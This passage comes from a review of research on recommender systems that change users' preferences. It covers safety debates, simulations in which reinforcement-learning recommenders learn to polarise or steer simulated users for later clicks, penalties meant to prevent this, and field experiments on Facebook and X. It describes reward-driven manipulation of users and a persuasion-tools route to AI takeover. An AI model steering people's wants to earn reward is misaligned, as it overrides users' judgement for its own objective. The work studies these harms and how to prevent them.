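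Shah also thought that recommenders were the wrong sort of system to learn from. In his view, the core of the alignment problem is an AI that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations its designers never saw, and recommenders do neither. Vendrov called this the real crux. He answered that a small but growing share of recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, and that these could pursue an objective through complex new sequences of actions while continually facing new situations. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. He said that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are better understood as repeating whatever worked in the past, with possible exceptions only among the very largest, such as the game-playing systems AlphaZero and AlphaStar.

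The public evidence could not settle this, since neither YouTube's report nor Facebook's paper shows a recommender making plans. YouTube had reported success with reinforcement learning in 2019. Facebook had experimented with a method that considers later rewards when deciding which notifications to send, but a reader of zdgroff's post observed that Facebook's paper left it unclear whether a method that looks only one step ahead would have done as well.

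But a system can manipulate preferences without planning. If sequences of videos that shift people's tastes earn more clicks over a month, training will favour them, and the system just repeats what worked. Shah's point therefore weakens the case for treating recommenders as practice for advanced AI, but it hardly reduces the worry that recommenders change what people want.

Shah read the case for worrying about recommender systems, looked for arguments on both sides to include in his Alignment Newsletter, and explained publicly why he would prioritise other work. His reasons responded to claims about addiction and polarisation and to the promise of spillover. The exchange barely touched on preference change, although he had agreed in his debate with Dai that someone would eventually have to solve that problem.

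### Using feeds to improve people

In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020), Lê Nguyên Hoang went further than Vendrov and Nixon, arguing that aligning today's algorithms was the greatest priority of all, whether or not one feared advanced AI. He reasoned that most good causes depend on information and that algorithms now control its flow. He wrote that people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day and that 70 per cent of that viewing came from recommendations.

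Hoang went through the causes that effective altruists favour. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, so if better information could have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, a recommender that promoted vaccination might save thousands of lives a year. Feeds could also encourage people to try meat substitutes, draw biologists into research on them, and reward intellectual honesty. Recruitment mattered most to him. Scientists, engineers and politicians who would dismiss talk of future superintelligence might agree to work on YouTube's recommender, and the field would need thousands of them.

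Hoang took it as established that repeated exposure shapes what people believe and prefer, and he wanted to use that influence for good, so much of his programme consists of deliberately changing preferences. One reader objected that it promoted Hoang's own values, since the average meat eater probably does not want videos about animal suffering, and that any ideology could describe promoting itself as alignment. Hoang hoped the recommendations would bring people closer to what they truly desire, but he proposed no way to check whether they did. The change would resemble education if people would endorse it and could see how it was happening. But a recommender that quietly made people want better things would still bypass their judgement.

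Other readers complained that he had not compared his cause with any others. Hoang wrote that he had encountered a sort of contempt for short-term work among effective altruists. This is only his impression, but it is consistent with Shah's advice to work on advanced AI directly.

### Persuasion as a route to takeover

The subject seemed more important to safety researchers when someone linked it to losing control of the future. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) took up Dai's fear of systems that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation. He expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, and did not expect AI to drive the world insane, but he thought that even a modest shift in favour of persuasion would matter.

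Some of the tools he described were familiar, such as the feeds that select people's news and the analysis that political campaigns use to target voters. Others hardly existed yet, such as a popular chatbot that a company might retrain to promote an ideology, or a "coach" that might listen to a conversation and advise one side on how to win the other over. He thought these tools could become powerful well before AI matched human intelligence, because language models were improving quickly and could easily measure traits such as ideology, which would let developers train systems directly to change them. A persuasion system could also learn from millions of conversations, while a human propagandist learns slowly from a few campaigns.

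Kokotajlo thought the likely result of persuasion tools was a world with fewer and stronger ideologies. People would use the tools on their rivals, and on themselves to become more faithful believers. Such a society would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of AI. He reasoned that humanity loses control once it is too late to prevent an AI takeover, which may be well before the takeover itself, so worse public reasoning would bring that point closer. He gave a 5 per cent chance that persuasion tools would matter more than alignment as usually understood.

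This argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about manipulation, but mainly because it could lead to some other disaster. It would hardly apply to someone whose wants drift over ten years of contented scrolling, with no effect on politics or on AI. In the comments, Kokotajlo said he meant to cover beliefs as well as values, and most of his examples fit beliefs better. He also doubted that effective altruists could do much to prevent the damage, and thought the topic might not be very neglected, since many people were already warning about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms.

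When Kokotajlo joined the discussion under Shah's note, Shah distinguished the claim that recommenders cause polarisation as a side effect of maximising engagement from the claim that people might build tools designed to persuade. Shah thought the first claim needed evidence that he hadn't seen. He was confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried, which left open whether they would try and what would happen if they did. Kokotajlo accepted this and said that he wasn't at all confident about the side effect either.

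They still disagreed about the tools. Shah listed the assumptions in Kokotajlo's story, including that people would build such systems instead of banning them and that AI built to counter propaganda would fail. He suspected that this AI might succeed. He argued that fact-checkers fall behind today partly because people enjoy starting controversies more than checking them, and that an AI would have no such preference. Kokotajlo replied that each political camp would build defences that overlooked its own propaganda, and that the internet had made facts easy to look up without making public debate more truthful.

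The distinction is useful because it keeps evidence for one claim from being counted as evidence for the other. A laboratory demonstration that a chatbot can persuade people is little evidence of what YouTube does to its viewers. But the distinction is based on what a system's designers intend, and preference manipulation can fall between the two categories. When a recommender shifts users' tastes because doing so earned clicks in training, the shift is a side effect that no one at the company intended, but it is also how the system earns its reward.

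### What came of the proposal

The proposal was well received. The Centre for Effective Altruism awarded it third place and $250 in the forum's monthly prize (CEA, 2019). Forum writers later cited it in lists of possible causes in 2020 and in an essay on ideological fanaticism in February 2026.

The proposal also led to research. Vendrov and Nixon joined Jonathan Stray and two others to write *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), on how companies had changed real recommenders for the sake of human values. The paper treated recommenders as a case of the alignment problem, with the goals of users, designers and society all to be considered. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held a workshop whose participants compiled the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, their ideas for future work included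 clearer controls for users, rankings informed by surveys, and a marketplace in which people could choose between feeds. The subject also gained a place in AI safety research. *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021) introduces Stray as a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah had been a student.

Most of this work is about how a feed can serve people's values better, so it relies on those values being a reasonably stable guide. A few people have continued to consider the longer-term worry. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* connects feeds to the danger that some bad feature of human culture becomes fixed for a very long time.

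Five years after the proposal, Vendrov was still unsure how much harm feeds do. In an interview with the forecasting group Sentinel, he described watching short videos for three hours and then realising that he hadn't enjoyed them. But he also thought that people sometimes just need a distraction, and that without YouTube some of them might watch television for seven hours a day.

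## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift preferences

Shah had asked for randomised trials, but outsiders could not run them on YouTube or Facebook, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that the companies have little reason to demonstrate manipulation by their own products. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers built small simulated recommenders with simulated users whose tastes could change. Such simulations can show whether an ordinary learning algorithm, trained only to collect clicks, will learn to change its users' tastes in order to get more of them, though they can't show whether YouTube changes what people want.

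### Why a longer horizon makes steering pay

Suppose a feed can show two kinds of item, calm and outrage. At first, a user clicks on calm items 50 per cent of the time and on outrage items 30 per cent of the time. Each outrage item the feed shows raises the user's chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. Calm items have no such effect.

Calm items are better for the next click alone. A feed that shows only outrage averages 0.30 clicks from the first item, 0.35 from the second, 0.40 from the third and so on. After nine items its expected total is 4.5 clicks, the same as for nine calm items. From then on it is ahead, and over twenty items it collects 13.25 expected clicks, against 10 for calm items. A far-sighted system therefore has an incentive to steer the user, while a short-sighted one does not. The two systems have the same reward function, one point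 per click, and differ only in their planning horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards are counted.

Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's value for each step it is delayed. At 0, only the next click counts. If the feed in this example runs indefinitely, steering produces more total discounted reward than not steering once the discount factor exceeds about 0.82. The far-sighted systems in two of the studies below used 0.99 and 0.999.

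A recommender with a short horizon can still change its users. If the feed happens to show five outrage items, perhaps as part of routine experimentation, the user will have a 55 per cent chance of clicking on the sixth. Even a short-sighted system will then show only outrage, and the user will keep changing. A reader gave this simpler explanation when zdgroff asked for evidence of Russell's claim, and suggested a way to tell the two explanations apart. The algorithm would choose between an item that people will probably click on and another that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. If it picks the second, it must be gaining from the change itself.

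### Incentives that a new training method can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own input data. A recommender can do this by changing who uses a site or what they are interested in. Such changes aren't necessarily bad. For example, a working collision alarm changes its data by preventing crashes. But if engineers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

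Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but a system behaves as if it didn't. Developers often depend on this without knowing it, because a system trained only on immediate results doesn't learn the later benefit of changing users. The researchers tested whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal the incentive. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from immediate results, but the selection step favours any copy that does well at the end of the interval, including one whose earlier choices made its later task easier.

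They first tested this on problems small enough to make the system's behavior unambiguous. In one, a system plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperating therefore represents steering, because it gives up reward now for more later. Ordinary short-sighted systems almost always defected, as intended. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each available action, also went wrong in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore the future. A system that tends to repeat itself usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. It then wrongly attributes the higher reward to its current move.

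The researchers then built a toy news site. At each step the simulation draws a type of user, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top. Users who like what they see become more likely to return, and showing them a topic always increases their interest in it. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent showed the extra shift, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive.

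Krueger and colleagues stress that some shift was certain because they built it into the simulated site, so their result is the difference between the two training methods. The evidence for the rule they wrote is also thin. They cite research in which people who had seen a fake news story later rated it as more accurate, but that is a change in belief, and Krueger and colleagues only presume that interest changes too.

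Their proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps moving each system to a different copy of the environment, so that a system that changes its users doesn't collect their later clicks. It worked on the small tests but failed on the news site. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the news site simulation and found out why. Swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topic, so their interests eventually moved further than they did without swapping.

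Farquhar and colleagues instead train a system to ignore any reward it gains by influencing the user's preferences. In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, because the short path earns ten points and the long one earns one. The modified agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. In the calm-and-outrage feed, a system trained this way would value twenty outrage items at today's click rate of 30 per cent, which gives six clicks, so it would show calm items.

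On the toy news site, three versions of the method reduced the drift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations moved people's interests somewhat, because every article shown had that effect. Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is therefore enough only if those preferences hold steady when nothing is pushing them in a particular direction. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly steady in this sense, since people hear arguments from many sides.

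### Polarising users to earn later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, came closer to the experiment that zdgroff's reader had proposed. They start with a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if changing the user's opinions would raise the expected reward. A system "exploits" it if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations left users unchanged. Researchers can create that condition in a simulation by switching off the effect of recommendations on users, but they can't do this on a live platform.

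In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. Other users are moderate left or centrist, and the right-wing users mirror those on the left. Showing partisans an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75 per cent chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

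They trained the recommender by Q-learning, this time with a long horizon, and it learned to treat left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, mostly got what they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy on partisan users it had not seen in training.

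The simpler explanation can't account for the second stage, because the recommender was choosing articles that the user would probably ignore. So an ordinary algorithm can learn to change users to get clicks later, at least in a simulation that includes little besides this effect. The simulated user stays for all 30 articles, whereas a real left-wing reader might close the app after seven hostile ones in a row. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their result can't show which of these a real system would change.

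The gain from tampering was also small. A crude strategy got about as many clicks by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The result also gives some support to zdgroff's suspicion that steering adds little to what a system earns by matching existing tastes. But the comparison is imperfect because the crude strategy's random articles include some from the opposing side, which also polarises users a little.

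In a follow-up master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained some recommenders with rewards for polarising simulated users and others with rewards for depolarising them. Shah had wanted to keep this kind of deliberate persuasion separate from side effects of engagement.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

In a 2022 study, Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed that before a company launches a new recommender, it should predict how the system would change its users, judge whether the change is acceptable, and if necessary train the system to avoid causing it.

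The model represents the user's preferences and each item of content as arrows of equal length. The more closely the two arrows align, the more engagement the item produces. Engagement at step t is xₜ·uₜ, where xₜ is the chosen item and uₜ is the user's preferences at that step. Users usually pick items they like, with some randomness. Their preferences then change by a rule adapted from economics, drifting toward "convenient" preferences, the ones they expect their future feed to satisfy. Users also choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, which builds in Russell's idea that a recommender can gain by making people predictable.

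A company wouldn't know these rules about how preferences change, so the researchers didn't give them to the prediction model. They simulated 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, trained a neural network on three quarters of them and kept the rest to check its predictions. The network learned to estimate a user's current preferences from past choices and predict the next choice from that estimate. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a feed, used the network to simulate the user's response, added this to the history and repeated. The network did almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

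The network relied on the researchers' assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable because many combinations of preferences and habits of choosing could produce the same clicks. The network's predictions still worked when the assumption was moderately wrong, but they got worse as the error grew.

Carroll and colleagues then had to decide which changes to avoid. They named some "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and treated anything far from these as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift was no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they called the natural shift, was how the user's preferences would change on a feed that picked items at random.

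They measured the distance between the actual shift and a safe one as

D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ ]

where sₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift, E for the expected value and Σ for the sum over all steps. The distance is large when the items please the user whom the recommender has produced but would not have pleased the user who changed safely. Subtracting a penalty for each distance from engagement, and collecting the terms, gives a new goal for training:

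Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ) ]

Here u₀ denotes the user's initial preferences, nₜ denotes the preferences the user would have had on a random feed, and a and b are their weights. In effect, three versions of the user judge every item. The researchers weighted all three equally and compared four recommenders. The scores below come from tests that used the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement of the user as changed | Value to the initial user | Value to the user of a random feed |
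|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences to a region where the users were predictable. The items it showed them would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender left users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

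Carroll and colleagues say the penalty lowers engagement slightly, but the drop is about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised far-sighted system. YouTube had celebrated a change that raised views by nearly 1 per cent, so it is hard to imagine a company voluntarily accepting a drop that large. The penalty looks more acceptable for a company that still uses short-sighted recommenders, since the penalised system's engagement was only about 8 per cent lower than theirs.

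The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the system on simulated responses from their neural network, as a company would have to do. But the network made the unpenalised system look safer than it was, estimating its value to the initial user at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The network still ranked the systems correctly, which is enough for choosing between two recommenders but not for deciding whether either is safe. The training data were also unusually helpful, because half of the histories came from a recommender that used the random feed's mix of content 80 per cent of the time. Few platforms would have so much data of that kind.

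The researchers acknowledge most of this. They chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they could not guarantee that the results would apply to real people. They also concede that "preferences" in their model means whatever drives the next choice. The model does not represent what a person wants on reflection, so it can show that someone has changed but not whether they would endorse the change.

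### Which version of the user to protect

Choosing a safe shift is a value judgement, and it can determine whether a system steers the user. In the calm-and-outrage example, twenty calm items get 10 expected clicks from any version of the user. Twenty outrage items get 13.25 from the user after the feed has changed them, but only 6 from the user as they were at the start. If both versions count equally, outrage scores 19.25 in total and calm scores 20, so the system doesn't steer the user towards outrage.

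The result changes if the baseline is the user of a random feed instead of the initial user. A random feed would show outrage half the time, so it would also give the user a taste for outrage, and that user would click on about 10.7 of the twenty outrage items. Outrage then scores about 23.9 against 20 for calm, and the system steers the user despite the penalty. The weights also matter. With the initial user as the baseline, the penalty that prevented steering over twenty items fails over thirty, because outrage scores 30.25 and calm scores 30.

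A random feed is an odd standard for what is natural. Carroll and colleagues used random selection to approximate a person who could see all the content and choose freely, because nobody can collect data on such a person. But a random feed reflects whatever creators have uploaded, and creators make what earlier recommenders rewarded. On a site full of outrage, a preference for outrage will therefore count as natural.

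Initial preferences have different problems. Other feeds may have shaped a user before a platform first records their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that past recommenders have already influenced the users in existing data. They also don't want to freeze people's preferences. A penalty for any change would apply equally to a feed that introduced someone to opera and one that introduced them to conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns about societies stuck with outgrown values, based on a model in which AI assistants pull simulated people toward a record of their past values. That model makes the large assumption that every set of conditions has a best set of values.

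Krueger and colleagues hoped to avoid choosing a baseline. They thought a system with no incentive to affect preferences was often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But the method Farquhar and colleagues developed also has to assume how preferences would have changed by default, so the choice of baseline matters less but is still necessary.

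### Who took the work up

These studies span several research communities. Krueger and Maharaj worked at a machine learning institute in Montreal, and Leike began the work at DeepMind, whose safety team commented on it. Farquhar and colleagues, from Oxford and DeepMind, published at AAAI, a general AI conference. Kasirzadeh, of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, and Evans, of the Australian National University, labelled their paper both AI safety and AI ethics. They published it in 2023 at AIES, an ethics conference, after getting comments at a RecSys workshop. Carroll's group presented an early version at RecSys in 2021 and the full study at ICML, a machine learning conference.

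Only a few researchers carried the problem of preference manipulation into all three fields. Kasirzadeh and Evans thanked Carroll, Everitt and Farquhar for comments, and Carroll and colleagues thanked Krueger and Stray. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues had expected practitioners to neglect hidden incentives because nobody had yet identified them, but that was no longer a good excuse after these papers.

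*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of methods for training chatbots, cites Carroll's work on both preference shifts and manipulation. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) thanks Carroll for insights into models of changing preferences. Its funders included LinkedIn and the retailer Wayfair. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed treating alignment as the control of how preferences develop, with limits on an AI system's influence, though their framework is theoretical. These papers are evidence that other researchers read the work, but not that any platform has put a penalty into a live feed.

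CITRIS, a University of California research institute, also overstated the findings when it announced that the Berkeley-led study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". The systems were simulations that trained in less than half an hour on a laptop. Carroll and colleagues had written that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

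### What later simulations added

In all the early simulations, someone had to specify how tastes change. Language models can avoid this by playing the users. *SimUSER* (2025) put 50 such users on a film site that recommended only action and horror, and asked them to rate 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. Their ratings of the two genres rose, mainly after more than 20 pages, while their ratings of very different genres tended to fall. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that their simulator reproduces a known human tendency to like what is familiar. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model whose memory is full of horror films may rate horror highly just by continuing a pattern.

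Many similar projects have followed. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users personality, memory and the ability to reflect, and compares older recommenders with newer ones that generate their suggestions. But it measures how varied the recommendations are, not how users' wants change. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) studies opinions, and lists several other simulations in which language models argue on simulated social networks. The users in these simulations behave more richly than the five in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, but it is harder to tell why they change.

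*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) questions the assumption that users passively accept what a feed does to them. Its mathematical model includes users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing opinions. Under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions, and the users can be better off even though they see less content. This defence requires users to notice their opinions drifting, which is difficult when the change is slow.

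Optimizing for the long term, which made steering users worthwhile in the simulations, has become a common goal in industry. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender trained to keep people coming back. Retention takes a long time to measure, so the system uses earlier signs, including "rabbit hole" browsing from one item to the next. Live tests showed significant gains in engagement and retention. The paper treats users' changing interests as a technical difficulty because they make the training goals outdated, but a rise in retention could mean either that the system serves those interests better or that it has helped to change them.

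Experiments on real feeds have a similar ambiguity. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary change to a feed can change what the recommender learns about its users, so that it shows them different items after the experiment ends. People may then click differently even if their tastes have not changed.

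## What recommender researchers measured on real platforms

Recommender researchers had evidence that their systems influence users nearly a decade before anyone simulated that influence for AI safety. But they had their own terms for it, most of which describe data or the contents of a feed rather than what the user wants.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) blames many of the harms of social media partly on feedback loops like the one in Caleb Cain's viewing. A filter bubble is a feed that has narrowed to things its user already likes or agrees with. In preference amplification, the loop turns a mild taste into a strong one. Long-term user value is what a person gets from a product over months instead of in one session. Companies often estimate it from whether the person keeps coming back.

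A feedback loop between recommendations and clicks can run without changing anyone's taste. Suppose someone likes jazz and folk equally but happens to click on jazz twice on the first day. The feed then shows more jazz, most later clicks are on jazz, and after a month the log looks like a jazz fan's. The person may still like folk just as much but never see any.

Lerman recounts an experiment called MusicLab, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site, and its quality was a poor guide to its success. Early luck put some songs at the top, where more people noticed them. Lerman complains that researchers often treat behaviour, preferences and values as the same thing, and wants them to measure each separately.

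### Ratings that follow the prediction

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) studied preferences directly by testing whether the predicted rating a site displays changes the rating a person then gives. They had presented the experiments two years earlier at a RecSys conference workshop, and the details are in its proceedings, *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl.

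In the first experiment, people watched a television episode and rated it out of five stars. Those who first saw an invented prediction that they would give it 4.5 stars rated it 3.48 on average, and those who saw a prediction of 1.5 stars rated it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it an average of 3.22. The gap between the first two groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

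The effect was just as strong when people saw the prediction only after watching the episode. The prediction can't have changed how those people experienced the episode, so it must have changed how they turned that experience into a rating. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers said the system was still being tested, which suggests that people were treating the prediction as information and not just copying it.

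The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers raised or lowered its real predictions by 1.5 stars, and the two groups' ratings differed by 0.53 standard deviations. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each one-star change to the prediction moved their ratings by about a third of a star.

These are clear effects on what people say they like, but participants gave each rating on the spot, and nobody checked whether they later wanted more shows or jokes of the same kind. Later work treated the problem mainly as one of data quality. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that distorted ratings contaminate a recommender's inputs and make its future suggestions worse. One of its two remedies is an algorithm that corrects ratings after people submit them. Such a correction would protect the recommender from distorted answers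 but would not help a user whose tastes had really changed.

### Fixing one problem at a time

Vendrov and Nixon asked in a 2019 proposal why companies had not already aligned their recommenders. An engineer who worked on Netflix's replied, "I genuinely don't know what this means". The engineer was certain that people would choose Netflix's suggestions over random ones, so the system already served them in that basic sense. Any higher standard was hard to apply, because people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, few of them rate anything, and most ignore the controls a service offers. If Netflix followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled, the engineer would not know whether they had really wanted to cancel.

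Another reader suggested that a recommender should at least leave its users better off than they would be without it. This reader had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations and said that its recommender might fail the test. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems (2022)*, by a large group that included lawyers, psychologists and alignment researchers, later gave a fuller answer by listing the values that matter for recommenders and showing how to apply social science's measurement methods to them. The engineer's puzzle about which evidence of people's wants to trust gets harder if people acquired their taste for crime shows by watching them.

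In their 2021 paper on real recommenders, Stray and colleagues called platform companies' usual method "values engineering". A company notices a problem, such as clickbait, and defines it. It then collects examples that people have labelled and trains a classifier, a program that recognises new cases. Finally, it uses the classifier to adjust the feed by demoting the items directly, adding the classifier's measure to the system's training goal, or favouring updates that improve that measure.

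Early recommenders maximised clicks, which rewarded misleading headlines. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page before returning. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers to detect clickbait, using examples that people had labelled. These classifiers worked better than the hand-made measures. Twitter tested a classifier for toxic comments as part of a measure of "healthy conversations". In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a stand-in for well-being, but by 2021 it had published nothing about whether well-being improved.

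Stray and colleagues objected that this approach is always late. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and they notice the ones that affect their designers and the designers' friends. The approach works especially badly for preference change because a classifier labels items, not people. It can count the clickbait in a feed, but it can't tell that a user has come to like clickbait.

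### Why long-term metrics keep the incentive

A new metric can also bring a new problem. Stray and colleagues give the example of a company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in its app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Optimising for retention over weeks or months still leaves an incentive to change users, although it looks safer because people eventually leave a product that wastes their time.

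Users of a hypothetical recipe app open it three times a week. Better recipes would raise that to four. Stories about feuding celebrity chefs would interest hardly anyone at first, but after a few weeks many users would be in the habit of checking for news and would open the app five times a week. A system that maximises retention would therefore keep showing these stories, just as a far-sighted system steers users in the calm-and-outrage example.

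The Netflix engineer thought subscriptions gave the company a better goal than viewing time, since people should pay only for what they want. A subscription gives a company some reason to avoid shows that people watch and regret, provided they remember the regret when deciding whether to keep paying. But Galbraith's objection applies if the service has changed what they want. Stray and colleagues also recommend the monthly summary from the 2019 proposal, which would detect a binge that someone regrets but not a change in the person's goals.

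Retention can also rise when a service neither changes what people want nor provides it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users whose reflective side decides whether to press play and whose impulsive side decides how long to keep listening. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. If the singer keeps this person listening for ten songs and calm music for only five, the app gains by offering calm music only if the person refuses the singer more than half the time.

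In Shirali's model, users who refuse a suggestion give up some enjoyment now to get better suggestions later, so refusing is worthwhile only for those who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's goal, although the model assumes that their interests stay fixed throughout a session. A button that lets users signal strong disinterest with an extra click greatly reduces how far ahead they have to plan. This simple improvement would do more for people whose feeds don't reflect what they want than for people whose feeds have changed what they want.

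### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Shah called for randomised trials in 2021. Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already run some large ones together during the 2020 US election, but the results did not appear until 2023.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by looking for filter bubbles among all adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got about half their feed from sources that shared their politics and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

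The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For three months, they demoted all posts from the treatment group's like-minded friends, pages and groups, so that these sources supplied 36 per cent of the feed instead of 54 per cent. This group saw less uncivil language and less from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

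In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that other experiments on Meta's platforms, which limited reshared posts or removed political advertising, also found no effect on polarisation.

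This is good evidence that a few months of a different feed won't make Americans much less partisan, but it doesn't show that the feed has no effect. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They could have missed a smaller shift, which might still matter across 231 million monthly users. For ethical reasons, they also chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. Many participants had presumably used Facebook for years, and three months might not have been enough to reverse any effect of those years.

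Users in the treatment group saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. This may mean that their taste for such posts did not adapt to three months of a more mixed feed, or that the posts that still reached them were the ones they cared about most.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so outsiders could test the effects of switching in both directions at once. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

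Switching the algorithm on changed people's political attitudes, while switching it off had no measurable effect, as on Facebook. Among the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of attitudes to policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

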